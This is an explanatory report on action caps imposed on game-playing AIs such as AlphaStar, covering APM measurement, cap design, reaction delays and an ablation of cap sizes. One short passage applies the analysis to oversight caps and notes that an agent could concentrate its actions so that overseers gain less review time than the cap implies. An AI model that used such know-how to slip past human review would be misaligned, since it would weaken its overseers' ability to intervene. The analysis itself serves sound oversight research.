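# What action caps on game-playing AI show about how agents spend limited actions

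## What is an action cap, and why were game-playing AIs given one?

An action cap is a limit on how many actions an agent, here a game-playing program, may take in a given period. The best-known examples come from DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. Both programs played against professionals in 2018 and 2019. A computer can issue commands far faster than a person can move a mouse, so DeepMind and OpenAI held their programs to something closer to human speed.

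### The two games

StarCraft II, published by Blizzard Entertainment, is a real-time strategy game in which both players give orders continually instead of taking turns. They can see only part of the map. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), whose paper *StarCraft II* opened the game to AI researchers, write that a player has to gather resources, construct buildings that produce units, amass an army and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour, and a player may eventually control hundreds of units.

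Players split this work into macro and micro. Macro is running the economy and production, such as ordering a new worker on time. Micro is the detailed control of units in a fight, such as pulling one damaged soldier out of range while the others keep firing. The same player has to do both, so time spent on one is taken from the other. Weber (2011), in *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, warned that players who put too much effort into micro may fall behind in their economy.

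In Valve's Dota 2, two teams of five start in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a single hero with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main structure in the enemy base. One hero needs far fewer commands than an army does, so the number of commands matters less than in StarCraft. Speed matters mostly for reactions, such as interrupting an enemy's spell before it takes effect.

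### Counting speed

StarCraft players measure their speed in actions per minute, or APM. Someone who gives 25 commands in five seconds is playing at 300 APM for those five seconds. *Actions per Minute*, an entry in the StarCraft wiki Liquipedia, defines nearly everything a player does as an action, including selecting a unit or assigning a hotkey. But there is no standard way to count actions, and figures from different tools may not match.

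Many of these commands achieve nothing. Effective actions per minute, or EPM, is APM after the game has filtered out actions it counts as redundant. TechTerms gives the standard example of a player who right-clicks the same spot several times when one click would do. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2019) compared a match against the game's built-in opponent, played with deliberate extra clicking, with an ordinary match from the same day. The first averaged 130 APM and the second 50, but they went about equally well. These are only two games by a self-described weak player, but they show that raw APM can more than double with little effect on the quality of play. EPM is a better measure, but it doesn't measure usefulness, because a filter for repetition won't catch a foolish order that the player gives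 only once.

In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues put the usual human range at 30 to 300 actions per minute (APM), rising roughly with skill, with professionals often spiking above 500. These spikes are called bursts, a few seconds in which a player acts much faster than their own average. Korzekwa estimates that a very fast human can average well over 300 APM for several minutes and exceed 600 in a five-second burst.

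The kinds of commands in a burst matter as much as its speed. Korzekwa examined a ten-second stretch in which the top player Serral reached 600 APM, and found that about a third of the commands came from holding down a key to turn larvae into soldiers. Korzekwa then went through 15 replays of professional matches and sorted the peaks by whether the player was fighting at the time. Peaks often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but mostly lay between 200 and 350 in combat. After setting aside economic commands and spurious clicks, Korzekwa could not confidently find anyone above 400 to 450 in combat. The sorting relied on one non-expert's judgment, so the boundaries are approximate, but the gap is wide enough to matter when choosing a "human" limit. A cap set at the speed people reach while managing a base would let an AI act faster than people do in battle.

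Average APM is misleading too. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post announcing the program, charts a mean of 678 APM for the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch and only 390 for Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, the stronger of the two with the race used in the matches. DeepMind later clarified that TLO's figure was so high because of rapid-fire hotkeys and certain key bindings.

A designer who caps APM must also choose a period over which to count actions. With a limit of 300 actions per minute, an agent could sit idle for fifty seconds and then take all 300 in the last ten, a rate of 1,800 APM. A short rolling window prevents this by limiting the actions in every stretch of a fixed length, wherever the stretch begins. If the limit is 25 actions in any five seconds, an agent that has just taken 25 in two seconds must wait another three. If the count instead restarted every five seconds, the agent could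 take 25 actions at the end of one block and 25 more at the start of the next. Unused actions do not carry over, so the agent has the same 25 available after a minute of idleness as after five seconds. AlphaStar's published cap used a five-second window.

A reaction delay is the time between an event in the game and the agent's first response to it. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes matches between professionals and a fighting-game AI. The developers delayed the AI's decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds to match the average reaction time of professionals in that game. Unlike an action cap, this kind of delay doesn't limit how often the agent acts. The agent can still send many commands in quick succession, each based on the state of the game about a quarter of a second earlier.

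Games advance in small steps called frames, and frame skip is the number of frames between one decision of an agent and the next. A longer frame skip lowers the agent's maximum speed and can delay its response to a surprise. The StarCraft agents of Vinyals and colleagues (2017) acted once every eight frames, which the researchers equated to about 180 actions per minute (APM), a reasonable pace for an intermediate player. Frame skip can also serve purposes other than fairness. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons: it made the game run faster in training, and it brought the agent's reactions closer to the human scale.

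### Why designers capped their agents

Before AlphaStar, most StarCraft bots had no such limit. According to DeepMind, most controlled each unit independently and kept up thousands or even tens of thousands of actions per minute throughout a game. Weber had explained years earlier that bots can act this fast because they can send orders to all their units at once, while a person has to select and click.

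Speed on that scale did not make the bots good players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the scientific paper on AlphaStar, noted that no earlier StarCraft bot had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. But speed could win fights. StarCraft's combat is fine-grained enough that an outnumbered player can win through better control, and Korzekwa observed that simple bots had for years steered dozens of units individually in ways no human could. These bots still lost matches because the rest of their play was poor. If an agent also had a competent economy and a sensible plan, that speed might decide the match.

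Critics thought speed decided the matches in December 2018, when AlphaStar beat both TLO and MaNa by five games to none. Scientific American reported their objection that the program had superhuman speed and precision. DeepMind restricted AlphaStar's reflexes before it played the public on Blizzard's European servers. Korzekwa thought the critics were probably right about speed, but that this was much harder to prove than many of them supposed.

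One argument for a cap is that StarCraft's designers built the game around human limits on reaction time and action rate. Vinyals and colleagues argued in the AlphaStar paper that lifting those limits changes the nature of the game. Strategies that depend on overloading the opponent's attention, such as attacking in two places at once, also become much less effective against a player that can give thousands of orders a minute.

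The other argument is that winning by speed is poor evidence that an AI makes better decisions than people do. Korzekwa was interested in that question, since everyone already knows that computers are fast. A fairness cap, meaning an action cap or reaction delay that holds an AI to human physical limits in a contest, is meant to remove speed from the comparison.

An action cap can only partly make a match between a human and an AI fair. The AlphaStar team wrote that "there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time human–computer matches", and set its conditions in consultation with professional players and Blizzard employees. TLO called the result very fair, although by then he was a member of the team and a co-author of the paper. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) treats speed as one part of "output fairness", which covers the ways a player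 can act on the game. It lists six other dimensions, including what the player can perceive, how long it has practised and whether it gets tired or nervous. It concludes that a match that was fair on every dimension would need an opponent essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang's view that it was good for AlphaStar to exploit its own advantages, including speed, because the research was meant to lead to tools for real problems. They agree to the extent that a high rate of action that looks unfair in a game could be extremely desirable in other work. Capping actions for fairness therefore doesn't imply that slower is better, and a cap outside a contest would need a different justification.

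In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a similar cap for a match between his company's model Grok 5 and the best human team at League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2. The AI's reaction time and click rate would be held to average human levels, Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reported. Many current models, though, are too slow for a cap at human speed to affect them. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had general-purpose AI models play the original StarCraft against one another in real time. The ten best systems averaged between 8 and 26 APM, below the bottom of the human range, and none got past beginner level. Older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were still computing their next move.

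### What "reallocation" can mean

When a cap prevents an agent from taking all the actions it otherwise would, it has to give some up. Vinyals and colleagues described AlphaStar's limit as introducing an "action economy" in which the agent must prioritise. This report uses the word "reallocation" when a cap changes which actions an agent takes and when it takes them. The word can refer to three quite different things.

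An agent with a cap might waste fewer actions. Suppose it makes 300 actions a minute without a cap, 100 of them repeated clicks, and a cap of 200 makes it drop the repeats. Its army moves exactly as before, and the only sign of the cap is that effective actions per minute (EPM) are a larger share of total actions per minute (APM).

Or it might change its timing, doing less in quiet stretches and acting close to the limit in the moments that decide the game. Evidence for this would be bursts of actions that rise well above the agent's average rate and happen during battles. If the cap uses a short rolling window, the agent cannot save up actions over several minutes, but it can put off routine chores until a fight is over so that the fight gets nearly the whole allowance.

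The agent might also switch to a strategy that needs fewer actions. For example, it could build a few sturdy units instead of many fragile ones that survive only under constant attention. This change would show up in what the agent builds and when it attacks, even if the share of wasted clicks and the pattern of bursts stayed the same.

These differences matter for an oversight cap, a limit meant to give people time to notice, judge and stop what an AI agent does. If the agent meets the cap by dropping useless actions, or by taking the useful ones within a few seconds, people may gain much less time than they would expect from the size of the cap.

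Watching a capped agent play cannot establish any of the three. An agent may act fastest in battle because battles offer more useful actions, and it might do the same without a cap. Comparing it with people does not settle the matter either. AlphaStar began its training by imitating human replays, which DeepMind gave as part of the reason for its modest APM, so a human-looking rhythm could come from the replays rather than the cap.

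The test has to compare the same kind of agent with and without the cap, with the same training and opponents, and look at how each uses its actions. Researchers call this an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system and measures the effect on performance. The timing of the cap also matters, because imposing one on a finished agent shows what the agent loses, whereas training an agent under the cap from the start lets it learn a different way of playing. Vinyals and colleagues ran AlphaStar under a range of caps and with none, but their published results for those runs cover playing strength, not how the agents used their actions.

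## How did AlphaStar's limits work?

AlphaStar played under an action cap in both its December 2018 matches against TLO and MaNa and its 2019 games on Blizzard's servers. The first cap allowed up to 50 actions in five seconds, and the second allowed 22. DeepMind counted actions differently from how StarCraft II counts APM, so neither cap can be compared directly with a human player's APM. The 2019 version also had to use a camera, and both versions reacted with a delay.

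### The path of one action

AlphaStar plays through a data interface rather than a screen and mouse. Each observation the game sends lists up to 512 units and buildings with their type, position, health and other attributes, and includes a coarse map and totals such as the resources in hand. A neural network combines the observation with its memory of the game so far and produces one action.

Vinyals and colleagues divide that action into several fields. The network chooses what to do, which units should do it, where to aim the order, and how long to wait before its next observation. It also chooses whether the units should act immediately or finish their current task first, and whether to repeat the order. The network sets the wait in game steps, which last about 45 milliseconds each because StarCraft II advances 22.4 steps a second. If the network chooses "attack" and a wait of eight steps,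 the game runs for about 360 milliseconds before AlphaStar's next observation.

The action then passes through a monitoring layer, software between the agent and the game that counts recent actions and enforces the cap. Actions within the limit go on to the game. In the December 2018 version, the layer dropped any action over the limit instead of storing it for later, so the agent had to issue the order again for it to take effect. Vinyals and colleagues don't specify whether the 2019 layer also dropped actions over the limit. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), which describes a later DeepMind project with much the same interface, mentions only that "throttling" keeps the agent from issuing too many actions per second.

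If the layer drops excess actions, the sequence of an agent's actions matters a great deal, because the cap limits their number regardless of their importance. Suppose an agent uses its whole five-second allowance in two seconds, partly on trivial orders, and then needs to pull a damaged unit out of a fight. The layer would drop the retreat order, and the unit may die before the agent can issue it again.

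### The cap in the December 2018 matches

AlphaStar played TLO on 12 December 2018 and MaNa a week later, according to Korzekwa. DeepMind had consulted TLO and Blizzard about the cap and taken its values from statistics on human play. The cap combined four simultaneous limits: 600 actions per minute (APM) over 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over 60 seconds.

These limits work out to 50 actions in 5 seconds, 100 in 15 seconds, 160 in 30 seconds and 300 in 60 seconds.

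The schedule below shows what an agent could do if it always acted as early as the rules allowed. It is based on the stricter reading of the rules, in which all four periods are rolling windows, and gives times in whole seconds.

| Second | Actions taken | Total so far | Longest limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 50 | 100 | 15 seconds |
| 16 | 50 | 150 | 15 seconds |
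| 21 | 10 | 160 | 30 seconds |
| 31 | 50 | 210 | 30 seconds |
| 36 | 50 | 260 | 30 seconds |
| 46 | 40 | 300 | 60 seconds |
| 61 | 50 | 350 | 60 seconds |

After the first 50 actions, the agent has to wait until second 6. Another 50 then use up the 15-second allowance, so it can't act again until second 16, when the first 50 drop out of that window. At second 21, the 30-second limit leaves room for only ten actions. By second 46, the agent has used all 300 actions for the minute while acting in only seven of the first 60 seconds, and the pattern starts again at second 61.

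The four limits don't require an agent to spread its actions out within five seconds. They allow all 50 actions in a single second, a momentary rate of 3,000 APM. The game's clock would slow an agent that issues one order per game step, since it would need at least 2.2 seconds to issue 50 orders, but that is still more than 1,300 APM.

The limits over longer periods restricted sustained play. An agent that averaged the maximum 300 APM every minute could reach 600 APM for five seconds, twice its average, while one that averaged 100 APM could reach six times its average. The December cap therefore allowed large bursts after quiet stretches. AlphaStar averaged about 280 APM in these matches by the game's counter, and DeepMind later said that its bursts of effective actions were sometimes higher than either human player's.

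### The 2019 cap

For the games on Blizzard's servers, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or at most 264 a minute.

AlphaStar also had action limits over longer windows. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, the project's lead, Oriol Vinyals, said these were "just to ensure the average action rate is also reasonable". The article doesn't give their lengths or limits, and the scientific paper describes only the five-second window. A longer window has an effect only if it allows a lower average rate than the short one. The five-second rule already held AlphaStar to 264 actions per minute, so a longer-window limit of 300 would have changed nothing, while a limit of 200 would have forced it to slow down after a busy stretch.

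The limits tightened most for short bursts. The five-second allowance fell from 50 actions to 22, a cut of 56 percent, while the most AlphaStar could do in a minute fell from 300 to 264, or 12 percent, before any effect of the unpublished windows. An agent could fit 100 actions into seconds 1 to 6 of a fight under the old cap and 44 under the new one. The old burst ceiling was twice the one-minute ceiling, but the new five-second window alone set both at 264 APM.

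The new cap still did not control the timing of actions within the window. At one action per game step, AlphaStar could in principle use all 22 in about one second and then have none left for the next four. If it had to finish processing each action before starting the next, the burst would take about 2.4 seconds. The new cap would barely matter in a one-second clash, because the game's clock already limited the old version to about 22 actions in that time. The difference becomes large only in fights that last several seconds.

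The cap also did not limit how precise each action could be. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, a critique based on 90 replays and a small-scale reproduction of the program, points out that a person has to move the mouse to a unit, pick it out of a crowd and then move the mouse to a target, while AlphaStar does all of this immediately. AlphaStar's aim was not perfect. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that it could place a click to within about half the width of a mid-sized unit. Even so, 22 AlphaStar actions could accomplish more than 22 hurried human ones.

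### What counts as an action

The caps counted AlphaStar's own actions, which StarCraft II's APM display counts differently. The game counts selecting a unit or giving an order without a target as one action, and giving an order with a target, such as an attack on a particular spot, as two. It doesn't count camera movements.

A player who selects a soldier and orders it to attack a spot adds three to the game's action counter. AlphaStar does both in one action. DeepMind confirmed in a footnote to its October 2019 announcement that one agent action could count as up to three in the game. At that maximum, 22 agent actions in five seconds become 66 on the counter, or 792 actions per minute (APM). If the same conversion applied in December 2018, that version's 50 actions in five seconds could register as 1,800 APM. This would help explain why viewers saw AlphaStar's displayed APM rise well above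 DeepMind's limit of 600.

DeepMind took the limits in AlphaStar's first cap from human statistics but applied them to agent actions. If those statistics used the game's APM, the cap was up to three times as generous as it appeared.

In 2019, by contrast, each camera movement counted toward AlphaStar's cap but added nothing to its APM. One capped action could therefore add anywhere from zero to three actions to the APM count, so no single factor converts the cap into APM. Vinyals and colleagues call the conversion "non-trivial".

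The 2019 cap covered only non-duplicate actions, though the paper doesn't define a duplicate. Exempting repeats can matter because some are useful orders rather than wasted clicks. When a Zerg player such as Serral holds down a key to turn larvae into soldiers, each repeat can produce another unit. Mathieu and colleagues describe an interface with a "repeat" field that lets the agent issue an order up to four times in one game step, which they say is mainly useful for building many Zerg units quickly.

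These rules help explain AlphaStar's APM in the 2019 games. Vinyals and colleagues measured the figures in the first three columns. The last two columns convert each peak into actions per five seconds and divide the result by the cap of 22, assuming the peaks were measured over five seconds, as they are in the game's live display.

| Race | Average APM | 99.9th percentile | Peak APM | Peak as actions in 5 seconds | Counted actions per capped action |
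|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 554 | 755 | 63 | 2.9 |
| Protoss | 205 | 537 | 621 | 52 | 2.4 |
| Zerg | 259 | 823 | 1,192 | 99 | 4.5 |

All three peaks are far above the nominal 264 APM. The three-for-one conversion can account for the Terran and Protoss peaks, which are below 792, but not for the Zerg peak of 1,192. Repeated orders are the likeliest explanation for the Zerg figure. If AlphaStar selected some larvae and issued a production order four times, the game would count five actions. If the monitoring layer counted those as one, 22 such orders in five seconds would register as 1,320 APM, which is above the Zerg peak. This explanation is inferred, and a cluster of ordinary orders could produce the same figure if the researchers measured the peaks over less than five seconds.

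If repeats do explain the highest Zerg figure, it probably comes from a moment of mass production and indicates little about how fast AlphaStar controlled units in battle. Human opponents' peaks are also a poor measure of control speed. The highest for a human Zerg player in these games was 4,199 APM, which nobody could reach with separate, considered commands.

### The camera

In December 2018 AlphaStar played as if fully zoomed out. It could read the attributes of every visible unit and give orders to its own units anywhere on the map without moving a camera. A person sees details only for the part of the map on screen and has to act to look elsewhere. DeepMind found that AlphaStar still shifted its attention from place to place about 30 times a minute, much like TLO and MaNa, but these shifts used none of its allowed actions, so all of them remained available for orders.

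DeepMind then trained a version that had to control the game's camera. It was almost as strong as the original in internal tests, but MaNa beat it in a live match in January 2019. That was one game against a prototype with seven days of training, so it doesn't show how much the camera contributed to the defeat.

The 2019 agent always had a camera, a virtual rectangle covering 32 by 20 units of game distance on a map several times as wide. For enemy units outside the rectangle, AlphaStar received only their owner, position and basic appearance, not details such as health. Some orders, including placing a building, needed a target inside the rectangle. Moving the camera counted as one of the 22 actions allowed in five seconds. If AlphaStar was fighting in one place and checked on another, moving the camera there and back left 20 actions for everything else in that time.

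The camera restriction made AlphaStar weaker. In tests by Vinyals and colleagues, agents trained only to imitate human replays won 96 percent of games against the built-in Elite opponent without the restriction and 87 percent with it. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of seeing less from the effect of spending actions on looking around.

Liu calls this a "fake camera" because AlphaStar could still see and select its own units when they were off screen. People can do something similar by assigning units to numbered groups in advance, but this is less flexible. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar couldn't act outside its camera view. More precisely, according to the scientific paper, the camera limited the targets of certain actions, but the agent could select units anywhere. The paper adds that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit this freedom, and attributes that to the agent's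 training on human games.

In the replays of the Protoss agent, Liu found that camera movements made up 32 percent of AlphaStar's actions and 50 percent of its opponents'. If the 32 percent also holds for the actions counted under the cap, AlphaStar used about 7 of every 22 actions to look around and had 15 left for orders. The difference in shares doesn't show that AlphaStar looked around less than its opponents, because people often slide the view across the map, which adds to their camera count, while AlphaStar always jumped straight to a new place.

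### Delays and self-chosen waits

AlphaStar reacted more slowly than its processing speed alone would suggest because it did not observe the game continuously. The 2019 version took about 110 milliseconds to receive and process an observation, choose an action and have it carried out. This processing delay occurred only in live games, not in training. AlphaStar also waited between observations, for 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes for several seconds. The 370-millisecond figure comes from the measured distribution; a diagram in the paper puts the typical requested wait at about 200 milliseconds.

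Suppose AlphaStar observes the game and chooses to wait 370 milliseconds before observing it again. It can respond in about 110 milliseconds to an enemy that appears just before the first observation, but it will take about 480 to respond to one that appears just after, because it won't see that enemy until the next observation. If every wait were exactly 370 milliseconds, the average response time to a surprise would be about 295 milliseconds.

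Uneven waits lengthen the average response to a surprise, because a surprise is more likely to fall within a long wait than a short one. If half the waits lasted 100 milliseconds and half lasted 640, the average wait would still be 370 milliseconds, but the average response to a surprise would rise to about 390. AlphaStar's average wait is therefore not the same as its average reaction time.

DeepMind reported an average delay of 350 milliseconds for the December 2018 version. About 250 milliseconds of this was the average interval between observations, 50 was the network's processing time, and 50 was communication with the game. Because the total includes the whole interval, it applies to an event that happens just after AlphaStar observes the game. If an event happened halfway through an interval of average length, AlphaStar would respond about 225 milliseconds later.

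AlphaStar first learned how long to wait between actions from replays of human games. DeepMind's training data kept only the moments when the player acted and recorded the time until the next action. The network learned to predict that interval along with the action itself. Reinforcement learning, in which the agent improves by playing and keeping what helps it win, could then lengthen or shorten these waits. The agent could also save up for something expensive by committing to do nothing for a while. The idea also appears in later programs such as DI-Star, an open-source StarCraft II agent described in *TacticCraft* (2025), which has a component that chooses the delay between actions.

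These waits usually kept AlphaStar below its cap. At one action per observation and an average of 370 milliseconds between observations, it would take 13 or 14 actions in five seconds, well below the cap of 22. The cap limited AlphaStar only when the network chose several much shorter waits in a row. Some recent agents have a firmer limit. The agent in *JEV-Star* (2026) plays full games of StarCraft II with at most one request per second to the model that chooses its actions, and the game continues while it waits for the answer.

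AlphaStar's network chose how long to wait before looking at the game again, and it could wait just one game step whenever that helped it win. The only delay it could not shorten was the 110 milliseconds of processing. The developers of the fighting-game AI imposed a delay of 230 milliseconds, more than twice as long, to match professional players.

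## How much playing strength did a tighter cap cost?

Halving AlphaStar's action cap barely reduced its playing strength, but cutting the cap to a tenth reduced it greatly. Raising the cap above its normal level also produced weaker agents. Vinyals and colleagues found this in an ablation, where they trained agents under different caps and measured how well each played.

### The ablation

The experiment was much smaller than AlphaStar's full training. All the agents played on one map, Kairos Junction, and both sides always played Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races. Training stopped after 10 billion steps, each made up of one observation and the action that follows it. In the full system, each agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second, and at that speed 10 billion steps take a little over two days. The agents that played on Blizzard's servers trained for 44 days.

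The full system also included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues left these out of the ablation. Each agent instead played half its training games against its current self and half against its own earlier versions, most often the ones it had the most trouble beating.

They then rated the agents on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. Each rating is based on 11,000 full games against a fixed group of opponents. The group included agents trained to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as building flying units early, and 40 earlier, weaker Protoss agents from the full training.

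| Cap relative to normal | Actions allowed in 5 seconds | Elo | Expected win rate of the normal-cap agent against this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 84% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 62% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 63% |
| No cap | no limit | 1,392 | 64% |

The rating of 0 is true by definition, because the scale's zero is a bot that never acts. Every other agent was strong by the standards of StarCraft software. The agent at 10 percent of the normal cap could take only about 26 actions a minute, but it rated 542 points above the game's built-in Elite opponent and 209 points above an agent trained only to imitate human replays. Imitation-trained agents ranked above 84 percent of human players online, although the 10 percent agent never played people.

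Cutting the cap to a quarter lowered AlphaStar's rating by 121 points. In another ablation in the same paper, Vinyals and colleagues removed the summaries of human strategies that guided its training, and the rating fell by 140. Cutting the cap to a tenth lowered it by 395 points, about as much as replacing the normal mix of training opponents with an evenly weighted selection of past versions. Removing human data altogether had a far larger effect, leaving an agent rated 149.

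### From ratings to win rates

The win rates in the table use an approximation from the paper, Φ(rating gap / 400), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The normal-cap agent and the 10 percent agent are 395 points apart, so the expected win rate is Φ(0.99), or 84 percent. For the 50 percent agent, the gap is 4 points and the expected win rate is Φ(0.01), or 50.4 percent.

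This conversion is only as reliable as the rating scale it uses. The chart sets zero at the bot that never acts, while the methods section sets it at the Elite bot. This discrepancy doesn't matter, because moving the zero changes every rating by the same amount, so the gaps between ratings stay the same.

Vinyals and colleagues present Φ(gap/400) as an approximation to 1/(1 + e^(−gap/400)), but the two diverge when the gap is large. For a gap of 395 points, the first gives 84 percent and the second gives 73 percent. The chess formula, which has 10 in place of e, gives 91 percent.

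One pair of players allows a rough check of the formulas. The imitation-trained agent rated 936, 333 points above the Elite bot's 603. The normal approximation predicts that the agent wins 80 percent of their games, the curve with e predicts 70 percent, and the chess formula predicts 87 percent. In direct tests, imitation-trained agents won between 87 and 96 percent, depending on the version. The normal approximation therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate the strength lost to a tight cap, and it may understate it. The most striking result doesn't depend on the formula, since all three predict that the normal-cap agent wins only 50 or 51 percent of games against the agent with half its allowance.

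A gap of 4 points is also too small to distinguish from chance. Over 11,000 games, chance alone makes a win rate uncertain by about half a percentage point, or roughly 5 rating points. The gaps of 121 points and more are far too large to result from chance in the games. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because two runs with identical settings can produce agents of different strength, and the chart shows only one rating for each cap.

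The win rates are also predictions from results against other opponents. StarCraft strategies can beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so an actual match between the normal-cap agent and the 10 percent agent could come out differently. The test opponents came from AlphaStar's regular training and presumably had the normal cap, so the ratings measure how much strength an agent loses by being slower than its opponent. If both sides had the same tight cap, neither would have an advantage from speed.

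### The price of an action

A simple model explains why the first cut to the cap reduced playing strength so little and later cuts reduced it so much. Suppose an agent has several opportunities to act, each with a known value, but can take only B actions. It should take the B most valuable opportunities. If the cap fell by one, it would lose the least valuable of these.

The table below lists ten orders an agent might give during a few seconds of battle. Their values are invented and add up to 100.

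| Rank | Possible order | Part of the fight? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pull back a unit that is about to die | Yes | 30 |
| 2 | Aim all fire at the most dangerous enemy | Yes | 20 |
| 3 | Cast a protective spell | Yes | 15 |
| 4 | Send in reinforcements | Yes | 10 |
| 5 | Start an overdue building | No | 9 |
| 6 | Order a new worker | No | 7 |
| 7 | Pull back a lightly damaged unit | Yes | 4 |
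| 8 | Look at a quiet corner of the map | No | 3 |
| 9 | Move an idle worker | No | 2 |
| 10 | Repeat the attack order | Yes | 0 |

With a budget of ten actions, the agent gives every order and collects a value of 100, though the last order adds nothing. Halving the budget to five lowers the value by only 16 percent, to 84, and the last order now adds 9. Cutting the budget from five to two removes only three more actions but lowers the value by another 34, more than twice the loss from the first cut.

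AlphaStar's ratings follow the same pattern. Dividing each change in rating by the change in the number of actions allowed per five seconds gives a rough estimate of how many Elo points each extra action added. The first two or so actions added about 520 points each. Each further action added about 83 points between the 10 and 25 percent caps, about 21 between 25 and 50 percent, and less than half a point between 50 and 100 percent.

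The half cap probably did constrain the agent. The AlphaStar that played online averaged 13 to 14 actions every five seconds, but the half cap allowed only 11. If the agents in the ablation would otherwise have kept a similar pace, the half cap routinely made them give up actions, although uncounted repeat orders may have made up some of the difference. The agent had all of its training to adjust to the cap, so the near-zero loss in playing strength already reflects any switch to a strategy that needs fewer actions.

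The model has an exact counterpart in research on reinforcement learning. In *Lazy-MDPs*, Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) gave agents an extra "lazy" action that leaves the decision to a default policy (a rule for choosing actions), which can be as crude as picking at random. Every other action incurs a fixed penalty, η. They define the "lazy-gap" in each situation as the value of the best action minus the expected value if the default policy makes the next choice. They prove that an agent following the optimal policy chooses its own action only where this gap is larger than η.

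In the example, the default is to do nothing, so the lazy-gap of an opportunity is its value. Any penalty between 7 and 9 makes the agent give the first five orders and skip the other five, as a budget of five does. In general, a limit on actions corresponds to a penalty per action. *Q-Learning Lagrange Policies for Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2021) uses this link for planners who must divide a fixed budget among many separate processes. Its method multiplies the cost of acting by λ, and as λ rises, the best policies favour the actions with the most "value for cost".

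Jacq and colleagues tested what happens as the penalty for acting rises. In a small grid of rooms, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, and it moved at random unless it took control. At a low penalty it took control in many places. At a higher one it did so mainly near the treasure and where it had to pass from one room to the next. In the video game Breakout, their agent took control only moments before it had to hit the ball.

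Under a hard limit, whether an action is worth taking also depends on how many are left. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds the number of remaining actions to the information the agent uses, so the agent can skip an opportunity it would otherwise take when few actions are left. The limit covers a whole episode, and the agent can save its actions for any point in it. AlphaStar would instead need to track how many actions it had taken in the last five seconds, which it could in principle do because its network receives its own past actions as input.

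Choosing when to act can be hard to learn. Mguni and colleagues split the decision between two policies, one for whether to act and one for what to do. In a driving task with a penalty for each use of the accelerator or brake, this design scored 2.63, while the same learning algorithm without the split scored 0.24. In a separate test, they varied the penalty for acting on a road with three zones, each with a different penalty for driving too slowly. As the penalty for acting rose, the agent prioritized the zones with the highest penalties for slow driving. AlphaStar had no separate policy for whether to act, but it chose its own waits, which gave it some control over when to act.

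Timing can matter even when the number of actions stays the same. *Learning When to Refine* (2026) describes a program that simulates physical systems and can make a fixed number of corrections as it runs. The adaptive methods all made 32 corrections in one simulation and 76 in another, so the differences in accuracy came from when they made them. In the second simulation, several simpler schedules gave worse results than making no corrections.

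Under the model, agents with a tighter cap should waste fewer actions, because they drop the least valuable ones first. In the example, the repeated attack order disappears as soon as the budget falls below ten. Their actions should also be more bunched, with a larger share going to decisive moments, provided that the valuable opportunities are themselves bunched. With ten actions the example agent spends six on the fight, or 60 percent, and with five it spends four, or 80 percent. Because the number of actions in the fight still falls, the agent's peak speed may well be lower than before.

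Both effects should be weak in the version of AlphaStar that played people. If the second half of its action allowance added almost no playing strength, saving or wasting actions would have made little difference to how well it played. The model predicts the clearest changes in the agents capped at 10 and 25 percent of that allowance.

### Why looser caps made weaker agents

In the model, a bigger budget can never hurt, because an agent can leave the extra actions unused. But doubling the cap lowered playing strength by 129 points, and removing the cap lowered it by 148. The explanation must therefore be something the model leaves out. The obvious candidate is learning, because the agent in the model already knows what every action is worth.

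Vinyals and colleagues had not expected this result. They suggest that agents with looser caps may have focused more on refining their micro than on learning varied strategies. This is plausible for agents that train mostly by playing themselves, because better control wins fights immediately, while an agent may lose many games with a new strategy before it can play it well. Varied strategies also mattered in the test, where the opponents included agents following 17 different strategies. The loss is about the same size as the 140 points AlphaStar lost without the summaries of human strategies, which is weak evidence for the suggestion.

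Jacq and colleagues produced a small-scale version of this trap by adding an apple with a small reward to the first room of their grid, well before the key and the treasure. Without a penalty for acting, the agent learned to go for the apple and never got any further. With a penalty of 0.03 it kept exploring and eventually found the treasure, and with a penalty of 0.05 it never chose to act. The parallel with AlphaStar is loose, because their agent moved at random when it didn't act, which is a way of exploring, while a tighter cap didn't add any random exploration to AlphaStar's play.

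Limited training could also explain the loss. In *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020) studied agents that had to repeat each action for a set number of steps. Repetition can lower the best possible performance but not raise it, because it removes options. But it makes learning easier, because an action held for longer has a more visible effect, so the agent can more easily work out its value.

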